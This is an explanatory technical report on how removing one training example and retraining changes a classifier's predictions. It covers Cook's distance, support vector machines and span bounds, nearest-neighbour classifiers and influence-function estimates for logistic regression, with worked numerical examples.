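# How Removing One Training Example Near the Decision Boundary Changes a Retrained Model's Predictions

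## What it means to remove one training example and retrain

Leave-one-out retraining measures how much a single training example affects a machine-learning model. An experimenter trains the model on all the data, removes one example, trains again on the rest, and compares the two results. This report covers classifiers, and in particular examples near the decision boundary, where the classifier's prediction changes from one class to another.

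A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from a training set, a list of examples that each pair an input with a label. The label is the input's correct class, or what somebody believed it to be. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the predictions match the labels as closely as the algorithm can make them. A test point is an input, usually from outside the training set, for which someone wants a prediction.

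Most two-class classifiers compute a score f(x) for the input x and compare it with a threshold. We can set the threshold at zero without loss of generality, so a positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), so a score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half.

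The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches, here the inputs with f(x) = 0. It is a straight line for a linear classifier with two features, but it can be a very convoluted surface for a neural network. An example's margin is how far it lies from the boundary, measured either by geometric distance or by the score f(x). The score is easier to compute but depends on scale. For example, multiplying a linear classifier's weights and constant by ten multiplies every score by ten without moving the boundary.

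The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines the leave-one-out influence of a training example on a test point as the model's loss (its numerical error) on that point after retraining without the example, minus its loss before the removal. A positive value means that the example had lowered the loss on that point. Measuring this influence for all n examples in a training set takes n + 1 training runs. The comparison assumes that everything else stays fixed, including the random seed that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. This assumption matters a good deal for neural networks. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the effect of single removals on a small network was visible only after averaging over a very large number of seeds.

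Removing an example from the training set takes away its pull on the decision boundary. Relabelling keeps the example but changes its label before retraining, which in a two-class problem takes away the original pull and also adds one in the opposite direction.

### Case deletion in regression

The idea predates modern machine learning and comes from linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measures how far the fitted coefficients move when an analyst deletes one observation, relative to the coefficients' statistical uncertainty. The effect counts as large if the deletion moves the estimate towards the edge of its confidence region.

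On the face of it this requires n + 1 regressions. Cook showed that one is enough, because for least squares the answer follows exactly from quantities in the full fit:

Dᵢ = (tᵢ² / p) × vᵢ / (1 − vᵢ)

Here p is the number of coefficients, and tᵢ is the observation's residual (the gap between the fitted and the actual value) divided by its standard error. The remaining term, vᵢ, is now called leverage, and it is large when the observation's inputs are unusual compared with the rest. So an observation can be influential because the model fits it badly, or because there are few observations near it to constrain the fit. In Cook's invented cases, an observation with a scaled residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 has the same influence as one with a scaled residual of 5.196 and a leverage of 0.25.

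Cook applied his measure to real employment data for 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 moved the estimated coefficients furthest, to the edge of their 35% confidence region. Yet 1956 had the largest scaled residual and 1962 the highest leverage, so an analyst who looked at either quantity alone would have missed 1951. In a second data set, with 13 observations, no deletion moved the estimate beyond the 10% region. Cook also extended the measure from the coefficients to the predicted value at a chosen input, which is closer to what matters for a classifier.

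Hammoudeh and Lowd trace leave-one-out influence to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) and credit that book with the name "case deletion diagnostics", though the 1977 paper already deletes cases one at a time. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981), Pregibon developed similar measures for logistic regression and warned that its fit is extremely sensitive to outlying responses and to extreme points among the inputs. In a classifier, an outlying response is an example whose label has very low probability under the model, so it lies far on the wrong side of the boundary. This is some reason to doubt that the most influential examples are simply the ones nearest the boundary.

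### Parameters, scores and classes

Removing a training example and retraining can change the model's parameters, its score for a given test point, or the class it predicts for that point. A change in predicted class is called a prediction flip. In a model defined by its parameters, a flip requires a change in score, which requires a change in parameters. But the parameters can change without affecting a given point's score, and the score can change without flipping the prediction. For example, suppose that removing one film review alters only the weight on the word "melodrama". Reviews without that word keep their old scores, and most reviews with it get a slightly different score but keep the same predicted class.

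Some measures of influence compare the parameters of the original and retrained models, while others compare their predictions. In the textbook chapter *Influential Instances*, Molnar describes DFBETA, which is the full model's parameters minus the retrained model's. It can't be used for models without weights, such as decision trees. A measure based on predictions works for any model, and Molnar demonstrates one on a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. Molnar trained the forest once on all 222 training penguins, then retrained it 222 times, leaving out a different penguin each time. Removing the most influential penguin changed the predicted probability of "female" by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

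An average shift in probability or a change in loss doesn't show how many penguins the model predicts to be a different sex after retraining. This matters for influence functions, formulas that estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) checked such estimates against actual retraining of a logistic regression on handwritten digits and found a close match, but the quantity compared was the change in loss.

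### When a removal flips a prediction

Write f(x) for the test point's score under the full model and g(x) for its score after the removal. The shift is Δ = g(x) − f(x). The prediction flips when f(x) and g(x) have opposite signs, which puts two demands on the shift:

- Δ must point towards the boundary, so its sign must be opposite to that of f(x).
- Δ must be at least as large as the score it has to cancel, so |Δ| ≥ |f(x)|. (With exact equality the test point lands on the boundary, and its class depends on how the program breaks ties.)

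If a test point has a score of 0.3, a shift of −0.4 flips the prediction, but a shift of −0.2 is too small to do so. A shift of +0.4 makes the original prediction more confident. With more than two classes, flipping the prediction requires overcoming the gap between the highest score and whichever other score overtakes it.

The same reasoning works for probabilities, with the distance from the threshold in place of the score. If the average penguin shift of 1.2 points lowered every bird's predicted probability of being female equally, a prediction of 51% female would flip at a threshold of 50%, but a prediction of 60% would not. Individual shifts can be much larger than the average. The threshold can also differ from 50%. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used 0.5 for most of their text-classification tasks but 0.25 for hate speech,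 where the classes were severely imbalanced. Moving the threshold changes which test points are close to flipping, even though the model and its scores stay the same.

Yang and colleagues also give a real case in which removing one training example would flip a prediction. Their logistic regression misclassified a film review as negative, although the reviewer praised the film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Their method identified a single training example whose removal would have reversed the prediction. It was a negative review that complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy" and had little in common with the first review beyond some shared vocabulary.

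For linear classifiers, we can sometimes tell whether the retrained model will classify a test point correctly without retraining or knowing the point's new score. *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* (2015) gives a method for the case where the test point is the removed example itself. The method computes a lower and an upper bound on the example's new score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). If the lower bound is above zero, the retrained model must classify the example correctly, and if the upper bound is below zero, it must misclassify it. We need to find the new score more precisely only if zero falls between the bounds.

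### Why this counts as interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model makes its predictions. Removing one training example and retraining shows whether a prediction would have been different without that example. Many other methods keep the model fixed and vary the input's features, but this one varies the training data, treating the model as a function of that data, as Molnar puts it. This can be useful in practice. Yang and colleagues imagine a student who disputes an automated essay grade by showing that it depends on a few training essays with questionable labels. But removing single examples can also miss real dependence. If either of two near-identical examples is enough to keep the boundary where it is, removing just one changes nothing, which could be misread as showing that neither matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a joint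 effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

### Two senses of "near the boundary"

"Near the decision boundary" can describe either the removed training example or the test point whose prediction might change. When the test point is near the boundary, |f(x)| is small, so a smaller shift is enough to flip its prediction. The removed example's nearness matters only through its effect on the size and direction of Δ, and whether removing an example near the boundary produces a large shift depends on the model and the rest of the data.

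Logistic regression gives some idea of what to expect. During training, each example pulls on the parameters in proportion to its residual, here the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. An example with a score of 5 on the correct side of the boundary has a residual of about 0.007. One exactly on the boundary has a residual of 0.5, and one with a score of 5 on the wrong side has a residual of about 0.993. The pull therefore keeps growing as an example crosses the boundary and moves deeper into the wrong class. "Far from the boundary" covers both the examples with the least pull and the examples with the most, and any expectation about far examples has to separate them. (In a support vector machine the contrast is starker, since examples far enough out on the correct side have no effect on the boundary at all.)

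| Removed example | Test point | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | The likeliest place for a flip, if the shift has the right direction and no similar examples hold the boundary in place |
| Near | Far | The score may move, but the class should stay the same |
| Far | Near | Usually no flip if the removed example was on its correct side; a flip is quite possible if it was on the wrong side |
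| Far | Far | No flip; the score may still move noticeably if the removed example was on the wrong side |

Later sections will test these expectations, and even the one in the first row is weaker than it looks. Two points can both be near the boundary but far from each other. That may not matter much in a linear classifier, because the boundary moves as a single line or plane, but a flexible model can bend its boundary in one region and leave it alone elsewhere. Even when the two points are close, removing one may not change the prediction for the other. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) takes the extreme case of a test point that exactly copies a training example, and argues that removing the original may hardly move the boundary or change the prediction for the copy. The obvious explanation is redundancy, meaning that similar examples remain in the training set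 and have much the same effect on the model.

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) offers some early support for the table's treatment of the removed example. Removing most training examples had little estimated effect, and a small fraction of examples accounted for most of the large effects. The high-sensitivity images shown in the paper looked ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. Ambiguous examples are plausibly near the boundary and mislabelled ones far on the wrong side of it, but this rests on a few images from two classes, and nobody measured their margins.

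The expectations in the rows with a far test point are less well supported. Yang and colleagues found many test points that their model classified with moderate or high confidence, but whose predicted class would flip if a relatively small set of training examples were removed. Those sets often contained tens of examples, so the result doesn't refute the expectation for a single removal. It does mean that a confident prediction can depend on fewer training examples than its score suggests.

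## Classifiers whose boundary rests on a few training points

For some classifiers, we can work out exactly how removing any one training example changes the predictions. The best known is the support vector machine, whose boundary depends on only some of the training examples, called support vectors. Removing any other example leaves the boundary unchanged. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example, so a removal can affect only the inputs that were closest to the removed example. Both classifiers are useful for checking the expectations in the table above because the effects can be calculated without approximation or training randomness.

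### The hard-margin support vector machine

Suppose that a straight line (a hyperplane, in more dimensions) can separate the two classes without error. Usually many different lines can. The hard-margin support vector machine chooses the one whose distance to the nearest training examples is as large as possible. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, writes this as an optimisation problem. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the feature weights and b is the constant, and the labels are y = +1 and y = −1. The scale of the score is free, so we can fix it by giving the nearest examples on each side a score of exactly +1 or −1. They then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and the largest distance comes from the smallest w:

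minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The solution comes with a weight αᵢ for each training example, known as its Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, the following conditions hold:

- w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, so the feature weights are a weighted sum of the training examples.
- Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, so the two classes carry equal total weight.
- αᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.
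- αᵢ(yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1) = 0 for every example.

The last condition means that each example has either zero weight or a score of exactly +1 or −1. The examples with positive weight are the support vectors, and no training example lies closer to the boundary than they do.

Removing any of the other examples leaves the boundary unchanged. If we remove an example with αᵢ = 0 and keep the old w and b, both sums stay the same, because the example contributed zero to each. The remaining constraints also still hold, so the old boundary meets all the optimality conditions of the smaller problem. Because the problem is convex, these conditions are sufficient for optimality, and retraining must give the old boundary back. Burges points out that removing all the non-support vectors together would give the same result.

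For far examples on their correct side, then, the table's "usually no flip" becomes "never".

### A worked example on a line

Suppose a support vector machine is trained on a single feature, with negative examples at −3 and −1 and positive examples at 1 and 4. The boundary is at 0, halfway between the closest opposite pair, −1 and 1. These two points are the support vectors, each with a weight of 0.5, and the score is f(x) = x. The model therefore classifies a test point at 0.5 as positive.

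| Training set | Removed example | New boundary | New score at 0.5 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| −3, −1, 1, 4 | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| −3, −1, 1, 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 | positive |
| −3, −1, 1, 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | negative |
| −3, −1, 1, 1.2, 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | positive |

Removing 4 or −3 does not change the boundary. Removing −1 moves the boundary away from the test point and raises its score. Removing 1 leaves 4 as the nearest positive example, so the boundary moves to 1.5 and the prediction flips.

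The last row adds a positive example at 1.2. Before the removal, it isn't a support vector and has no effect on the boundary. Once the example at 1 is removed, the one at 1.2 replaces it as a support vector, and the boundary moves by only 0.1 because the two examples are largely redundant. An exact copy of the removed example would have kept the boundary at 0.

On a line, the boundary moves by half the distance between the removed support vector and the next example of the same class. That distance is 3 without the twin and 0.2 with it, so the twin reduces the movement by a factor of 15. The example at 1 has the same margin and the same weight α in both training sets, so we can't predict how far the boundary will move from the removed example's distance to the boundary, or even from its weight in the trained model. We also need to know the position of the next example of the same class, which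 may have zero weight in the current model.

Even with the twin, the prediction for a test point at 0.05 would still change, because the point lies between the old boundary and the new one. This is consistent with the table's first row.

### Soft margins and misclassified examples

Real classes usually overlap, and then no boundary satisfies all the constraints. The soft-margin version gives each example an allowance ξᵢ ≥ 0 for falling short, at a price C that the user chooses:

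minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

The optimality conditions are nearly the same, but each weight now lies between 0 and C. An example whose score is beyond 1 on the correct side has zero weight, and removing it still changes nothing. An example with a weight strictly between 0 and C has a score of exactly +1 or −1, as before. An example that falls short of its constraint has the maximum weight, C. This includes every misclassified example, however far it is from the boundary.

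Burges compares the boundary to a stiff sheet, with each support vector pushing on it with a force αᵢ. At the solution, these forces balance. C is the largest force any one example can apply. Every misclassified example applies this maximum force, much as misclassified examples have the largest residuals in logistic regression.

Adding a mislabelled positive example at −4 to the original four points, with C = 1, gives the solution f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 and moves the boundary from 0 to −1. The new example has a score of −1.5, well on the wrong side, and a weight of 1. Removing it moves the boundary back to 0 and flips a test point at −0.5 from positive to negative. The correctly labelled example at 4 is also far from the boundary, but its weight is zero, so removing it has no effect. Both results match the table, so calling support vectors "the examples nearest the boundary" is accurate only for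 the hard-margin case.

The claim that removing a non-support vector changes nothing assumes that C stays fixed. Some programs minimise the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², which is equivalent to setting C = 1/(λn). With λ fixed, removing any example raises C slightly, which can move the boundary a little even if the example had no weight. This effect comes from the rescaling and does not depend on the example's position.

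Misclassified or unusual examples can also be redundant with each other. In *LOSDD*, Boiar, Liebig and Schubert (2022) studied one-class support vector machines, which detect outliers by drawing a boundary around unlabelled data. They found that outliers in the training data tend to become support vectors, so the boundary stretches to include them. Retraining without each point in turn exposed isolated outliers, but in a two-dimensional example it missed a sparse group in one corner, because the neighbours of each removed point kept the boundary in place. They uncovered the group by permanently removing the worst outlier, rescoring the remaining points, and repeating. After 15 removals, the boundary had split to follow the two real clusters.

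All of this, including the argument about zero weights, also applies to curved boundaries. A kernel function lets the machine fit a hyperplane in a transformed feature space, and that hyperplane can correspond to a curve in the original space. "Near the boundary" then refers to distance in the transformed space.

### Bounds on the leave-one-out error

The leave-one-out error is the share of training examples that the model misclassifies when each is left out of training in turn. The removed example is also the test point, so "near the boundary" means the same thing for both.

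Support vectors give an immediate bound on this error. If we remove a non-support vector, the boundary stays put, and the example was on the correct side of it with a score of at least 1 in size. The retrained model therefore classifies it correctly. Only support vectors can produce errors, and each can produce at most one:

leave-one-out error ≤ (number of support vectors) / n

A support vector machine with 50 support vectors among 1,000 training examples has a leave-one-out error of at most 5%, because removing any of the other 950 examples leaves its boundary unchanged. In *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines*, Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues (2002) combine this bound with a lemma that Luntz and Brailovsky published in 1969. According to the lemma, the leave-one-out error on n examples equals the test error of a machine trained on n − 1 examples, when both are averaged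 over random training sets. So a model that depends on few training examples should also generalise well.

The same count limits how many removals can change any predictions. In the 1,000-example case, at least 950 of the possible removals leave every prediction unchanged. But the count doesn't limit how many test predictions the other removals, at most 50, can flip.

The bound is often loose because it counts every support vector as an error. In the original four-point example, the bound is 2/4 but the actual error is 1/4. When the example at 1 is removed, it falls on the wrong side of the new boundary. When the one at −1 is removed, it falls exactly on the new boundary, which Chapelle and colleagues don't count as an error. Adding the twin at 1.2 reduces the actual error to zero, but the bound is still 2/5.

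To tighten the bound, we need to know how much a support vector's score falls when it is removed from the training set. In the hard-margin case, its score multiplied by its label (±1) is exactly 1 before removal, so the retrained model misclassifies it only if this value falls by more than 1. This is the flip condition from the previous section, with the removed example as the test point.

### The span of a support vector

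Vapnik and Chapelle (2000), in *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines*, introduced a geometric quantity called the span. The span Sₚ of a support vector xₚ is the distance from xₚ to the nearest point that is a weighted combination of the other support vectors, where the weights add up to 1 and some may be negative. If such a combination lies close to xₚ, the span is small and removing xₚ changes the model little.

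For example, suppose a training set has three positive examples at (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two negative ones at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The boundary is the horizontal axis. The middle positive example is the average of its two neighbours, so its span is zero. A solver may well give it a positive weight, but removing it leaves the boundary unchanged. Being a support vector is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an example's removal to change the boundary.

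The relation between span and score is simple if the removal doesn't change which of the other examples are support vectors, or which of them have reached the maximum weight C. Writing g for the retrained score, Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, give it as:

yₚ(f(xₚ) − g(xₚ)) = αₚSₚ²

The left-hand side is the fall in the example's score, measured in the direction of its label. A hard-margin support vector becomes a leave-one-out error exactly when αₚSₚ² exceeds 1. The formula includes the example's weight and its replaceability, which the simple count leaves out.

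The formula's assumption is restrictive, though, and fails when the removed example has a near twin. In the line example, the only other support vector is at −1, so the span of the example at 1 is 2. With α = 0.5, the formula predicts a fall of 0.5 × 2² = 2, from a score of 1 to −1. The actual new score is −0.2 without the twin and 0.82 with it. The formula predicts the correct class without the twin but the wrong class with it, because it omits the twin at 1.2, which becomes a support vector only after the removal.

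An example with only two support vectors is a harsh test. Chapelle and Vapnik acknowledge that the assumption fails in most cases, but report that the examples violating it are usually few compared with the number of support vectors. They tried the formula on images of handwritten digits, separating 0–4 from 5–9 with 23 training sets of 317 images each, and on a noisier breast-cancer data set with 200 training examples. In both, the predicted error closely followed the test error as they varied the machine's settings, and was lowest at the right settings. Computing the spans took about as long as training the machine once. So the formula seems reliable for the overall error rate, which is what they wanted it for, but less so for the effect of removing one particular example.

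There is also a guaranteed bound that doesn't need the assumption. For separable data, the number of leave-one-out errors is at most the largest span times D/M², where D is the diameter of the smallest sphere around the training data and M is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Earlier bounds used the diameter of a sphere in place of the span, and Vapnik and Chapelle proved that the span is always smaller, sometimes much smaller. The bound can still be useless on small data sets. For the four points on the line, it allows up to 2 × 7/1 = 14 errors.

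To find the exact effect of removing one support vector, we have to compute the new solution, but we don't have to retrain from scratch. Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* describes an algorithm that adds examples one at a time, maintaining the optimality conditions through a series of steps that can each be solved analytically. Running it in reverse removes an example and gives exact leave-one-out results.

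### Ruling out a flip without retraining

Often we only want to know whether a prediction could flip, and a range for the new score may be enough to tell. The method in *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification*, introduced above for the removed example, also gives such a range for any other test point. It applies to linear classifiers trained by minimising an average smooth loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖β‖², where β is the parameter vector and the score is f(x) = x·β.

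The idea is that the old parameters are almost optimal for the smaller training set, and the penalty limits how far away the new optimum can be. For the removal of a single example i, the theorem simplifies to the following. Define

v = β + ∇ℓᵢ(β)/λ

where ∇ℓᵢ(β) is the gradient of the removed example's loss under the old model. The new parameters must lie in a ball of radius ‖v‖/(2(n − 1)), and the old parameters lie on its surface. It follows that the shift Δ in a test point's score satisfies

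(x·v − ‖x‖‖v‖) / (2(n − 1)) ≤ Δ ≤ (x·v + ‖x‖‖v‖) / (2(n − 1))

In particular, |Δ| can't exceed ‖x‖‖v‖/(n − 1). If ‖x‖ = 1, ‖v‖ = 100 and n = 10,001, removing that example can't shift the score by more than 0.01, so a test point with |f(x)| above 0.01 keeps its class. Here |f(x)| measures how near the test point is to the boundary. The removed example's position matters through its gradient, which for logistic regression is its residual times its feature vector, so an example deep in the wrong class tends to give a wider range of possible shifts than one near the boundary.

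The permitted region contains the old parameters, so the range for the new score always includes the old score. The method can therefore rule out a flip but can never prove that one happened.

In experiments with logistic regression, the range rarely included zero, which would leave a prediction undecided. One data set, a9a, had 32,561 training examples and 16,281 test points. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, changing 0.01% of the training set (about three examples) left 0.4% of the test predictions undecided, and changing 1% left 3.5% undecided. With λ = 1, neither change left any predictions undecided, because a stronger penalty keeps the new parameters closer to the old ones. On a data set with more than 8 million training examples, with λ = 0.01 and a change of 0.01%, the calculation took 0.14 seconds, compared with 125 seconds for updating the model.

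For undecided predictions, the method can start retraining and stop as soon as the shrinking range no longer includes zero. On a data set of 16,100 examples, this cut the time for choosing λ by leave-one-out error from about 25,200 seconds to 1,200. On the data sets tested, nearly all test points were too far from the boundary for a handful of training examples to change their predicted class.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

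A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives each input the label of the closest stored example. Removing an example and retraining just means deleting it from the store. Leaving ties aside, removing example r flips the prediction for an input q exactly when:

- r is the nearest training example to q, and
- the second-nearest training example has a different label.

The first condition makes the effect local, because removing a training example can't change a prediction outside its cell, the region of inputs closer to it than to any other example. The cells form the Voronoi diagram of the training set, and the decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. An example can therefore affect a prediction only if its cell has such a wall. Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, calls these examples relevant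 and gives an algorithm that finds all of them. He also proves that removing all the irrelevant examples together leaves every prediction unchanged, as with non-support vectors.

Relevant examples can be much more numerous than support vectors. As a rough expectation for smooth data and smooth boundaries, Eppstein suggests that their number grows as n^((d−1)/d), where d is the number of features. Ignoring the constant factor, 10,000 examples would include about 100 relevant ones with two features and about 4,000 with ten. *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly* (2023) proves that, unless the points are in some special arrangement, no subset of the training set smaller than the set of relevant examples gives the same predictions everywhere. However, a relevant example may affect predictions only in a small region of the input space where no test point ever falls.

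For the four points on the line, the nearest-neighbour classifier has the same boundary as the support vector machine, and the boundary moves in the same way after each removal. The two classifiers differ once we add the mislabelled positive example at −4. The nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its boundary at 0 and gains a second one at −3.5, below which it classifies everything as positive. Removing the mislabelled example flips exactly those inputs. But in the soft-margin machine, removing it flipped the inputs between −1 and 0, which aren't particularly close to it, and left the inputs around −4 unchanged.

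A local change can still cover a large region. The cell of the example at −4 extends indefinitely to the left, so removing that example flips even a test point at −100, which is 96.5 units from the nearest boundary. This is an exception to the table's second row, in which a far test point should keep its class. Distance from the boundary does little to prevent a flip when a single training example determines the prediction for a whole region.

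Voting among three neighbours adds some protection. With two classes, removing r flips a three-neighbour prediction exactly when r is one of the three nearest examples, the vote is 2 to 1 with r in the majority, and the fourth-nearest example belongs to the minority class. If all three neighbours agree, one removal can't flip the prediction, because at least two of those votes remain. Removing a neighbour that voted with the minority can't flip it either.

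A nearly identical training example can protect a prediction less in a three-nearest-neighbour classifier than in a one-nearest-neighbour classifier or a support vector machine. In the five-point training set with positives at 1, 1.2 and 4 and negatives at −3 and −1, the three nearest neighbours of a test point at 0.4 are 1, 1.2 and −1, so the vote is 2 to 1 for positive. Removing 1 brings in −3, and the prediction flips to negative. With a single neighbour, the example at 1.2 would keep the prediction positive. The support vector machine's prediction would also stay positive, because its boundary moves only to 0.1. The amount of redundancy needed to preserve a prediction therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the data.

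The nearest-neighbour rule often matches a neural network's predictions, but removing the nearest training image and retraining usually doesn't change them. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared images using the numerical representations in a network's last layer. The label of a test image's nearest training image matched the network's prediction 99.8% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 88.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals). They then removed the nearest training image for each of 500 test images, retraining the network from scratch each time. The prediction changed for 0.8% of the MNIST images and 21.2% of the CIFAR-10 images.

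These flips don't follow the exact rule above, because retraining changes the network's parameters and hence the representations in which it measures similarity. Removing 20 neighbours instead of one did not make flips more common; the rates were 0.8% for MNIST and about 19.5% for CIFAR-10. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the loss. That is plausible for MNIST, but it doesn't explain why a fifth of the CIFAR-10 predictions flipped after just one image out of tens of thousands was removed. They report no comparison with networks retrained on the full data, so much of that figure could be chance variation between training runs.

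## Estimating the effect of one removal without retraining

Influence functions can estimate the effect of a removal for any model trained by minimising a smooth loss, whereas the span formula applies only to support vector machines. For logistic regression, the influence formula is simple enough to show how an example's distance from the boundary affects the shift Δ that its removal causes.

### Deriving the formula

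Suppose that training minimises the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓⱼ(θ)

Here θ is the vector of parameters and ℓⱼ(θ) is the loss on example j. Removing example i takes its weight in this average from 1/n to zero in one jump. The derivation in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* starts with a gradual change instead. Give example i a small extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise R(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

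∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

For small ε, the new parameters are close to the original ones, θ̂, and we can replace ∇R with its straight-line approximation around θ̂. The original model was already at its minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0 and the condition becomes

H(θ(ε) − θ̂) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, (1/n) Σ ∇²ℓⱼ(θ̂). It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. Solving for the change in parameters gives −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the parameters shift by about

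(1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

At the minimum of the training loss, the loss gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Removing one example makes the sum nonzero, and retraining moves the parameters until it is zero again. The parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat.

By the chain rule, the shift in a test point's score is about

Δ ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the test score with respect to the parameters. We don't need to invert H to use this. It is enough to solve one system of linear equations for H⁻¹∇f(x), then take one dot product for each training example. A single solution therefore ranks every possible removal by its estimated effect on that test point.

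Koh and Liang apply the chain rule to the test loss instead of the score. For logistic regression, this multiplies Δ, the change in the test point's score, by the point's residual, which is 0.5 at the boundary and close to 1 for a badly misclassified point. The largest changes in loss can therefore occur at test points that are too far on the wrong side of the boundary to change class, so we need Δ itself to predict flips.

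### Residual, leverage and similarity

In logistic regression, let the label y be 1 or 0 and let p be the predicted probability of class 1. The loss gradient of example i is −rᵢxᵢ, where rᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ is its residual. Each example j contributes pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)xⱼxⱼᵀ to the sum that defines H. The estimate becomes

Δ ≈ −rᵢ × xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ / n

To separate the removed example's features from its similarity to the test point, define uᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ / n, and define u in the same way for the test point. Then

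Δ ≈ −rᵢ × √uᵢ × √u × c

The value uᵢ is the logistic counterpart of the leverage in Cook's formula, before weighting by p(1 − p), so it is large when the example's features are unusual. The similarity c is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors once we allow for curvature, so it lies between −1 and 1. Removing a positive example lowers the scores of test points with positive c and raises the scores of those with negative c.

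Similarity in this sense can differ from visual resemblance. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise any test image of a 7. With H⁻¹ included, many of them instead lower the model's predicted probability that the test image is a 7.

Their hospital example shows how much unusual features can matter. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, and deliberately left only four children in the training set, three of whom had been readmitted. For one misclassified child in the test set, each of those four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, because little else in the data determined how the model should treat children.

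Looking only at residuals also misses some influential mistakes. In a spam data set, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels and ranked the emails by how much they estimated that removing each one would change the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking them in order of training loss, highest first.

Logistic regression limits one source of influence, since a residual can't exceed 1 in size. Residuals in least-squares regression have no limit, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a single outlier can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. Extreme features can still make uᵢ large in both models.

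### Safe examples, boundary examples and misfits

Suppose we remove one of three positive examples, with predicted probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1. To isolate the effect of their position, let uᵢ = 0.4 for all three, and let the test point have u = 0.4 and a similarity of 0.5 to each. The plain estimate is then −0.2 times the residual. (The last three columns use a correction explained below.)

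| Predicted probability | Residual | Plain estimate of Δ | p(1 − p) | Leverage h | Corrected estimate of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (safely correct) | 0.01 | −0.002 | 0.0099 | 0.004 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 (on the boundary) | 0.5 | −0.100 | 0.25 | 0.100 | −0.111 |
| 0.1 (misfit) | 0.9 | −0.180 | 0.09 | 0.036 | −0.187 |

Removing the boundary example shifts the score 50 times as much as removing the safe one, and removing the misfit shifts it 1.8 times as much as removing the boundary example. The first ratio can be arbitrarily large because a safely classified example's residual can be arbitrarily close to zero. A misfit's residual, however, is at most twice a boundary example's, so a boundary example with more unusual features, or more similarity to the test point, can easily outweigh a misfit. But misfits far from the boundary will often have unusual features too, because a large score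 in a linear model requires a large feature vector.

### The Newton correction

The plain estimate uses the curvature of the full training loss. But removing an example also removes its curvature, so the remaining loss is flatter and the parameters move further than this estimate predicts. We can correct for this by taking one step of Newton's method on the smaller training set, which minimises a quadratic approximation of the remaining loss.

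For logistic regression, the Newton step requires little extra work. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, give the result as the plain estimate multiplied by

1 / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)uᵢ

The factor is the same for every test point. The leverage hᵢ is roughly the example's own share of the curvature in its direction. If k examples have identical features and nothing else affects the model in that direction, each has a leverage of 1/k.

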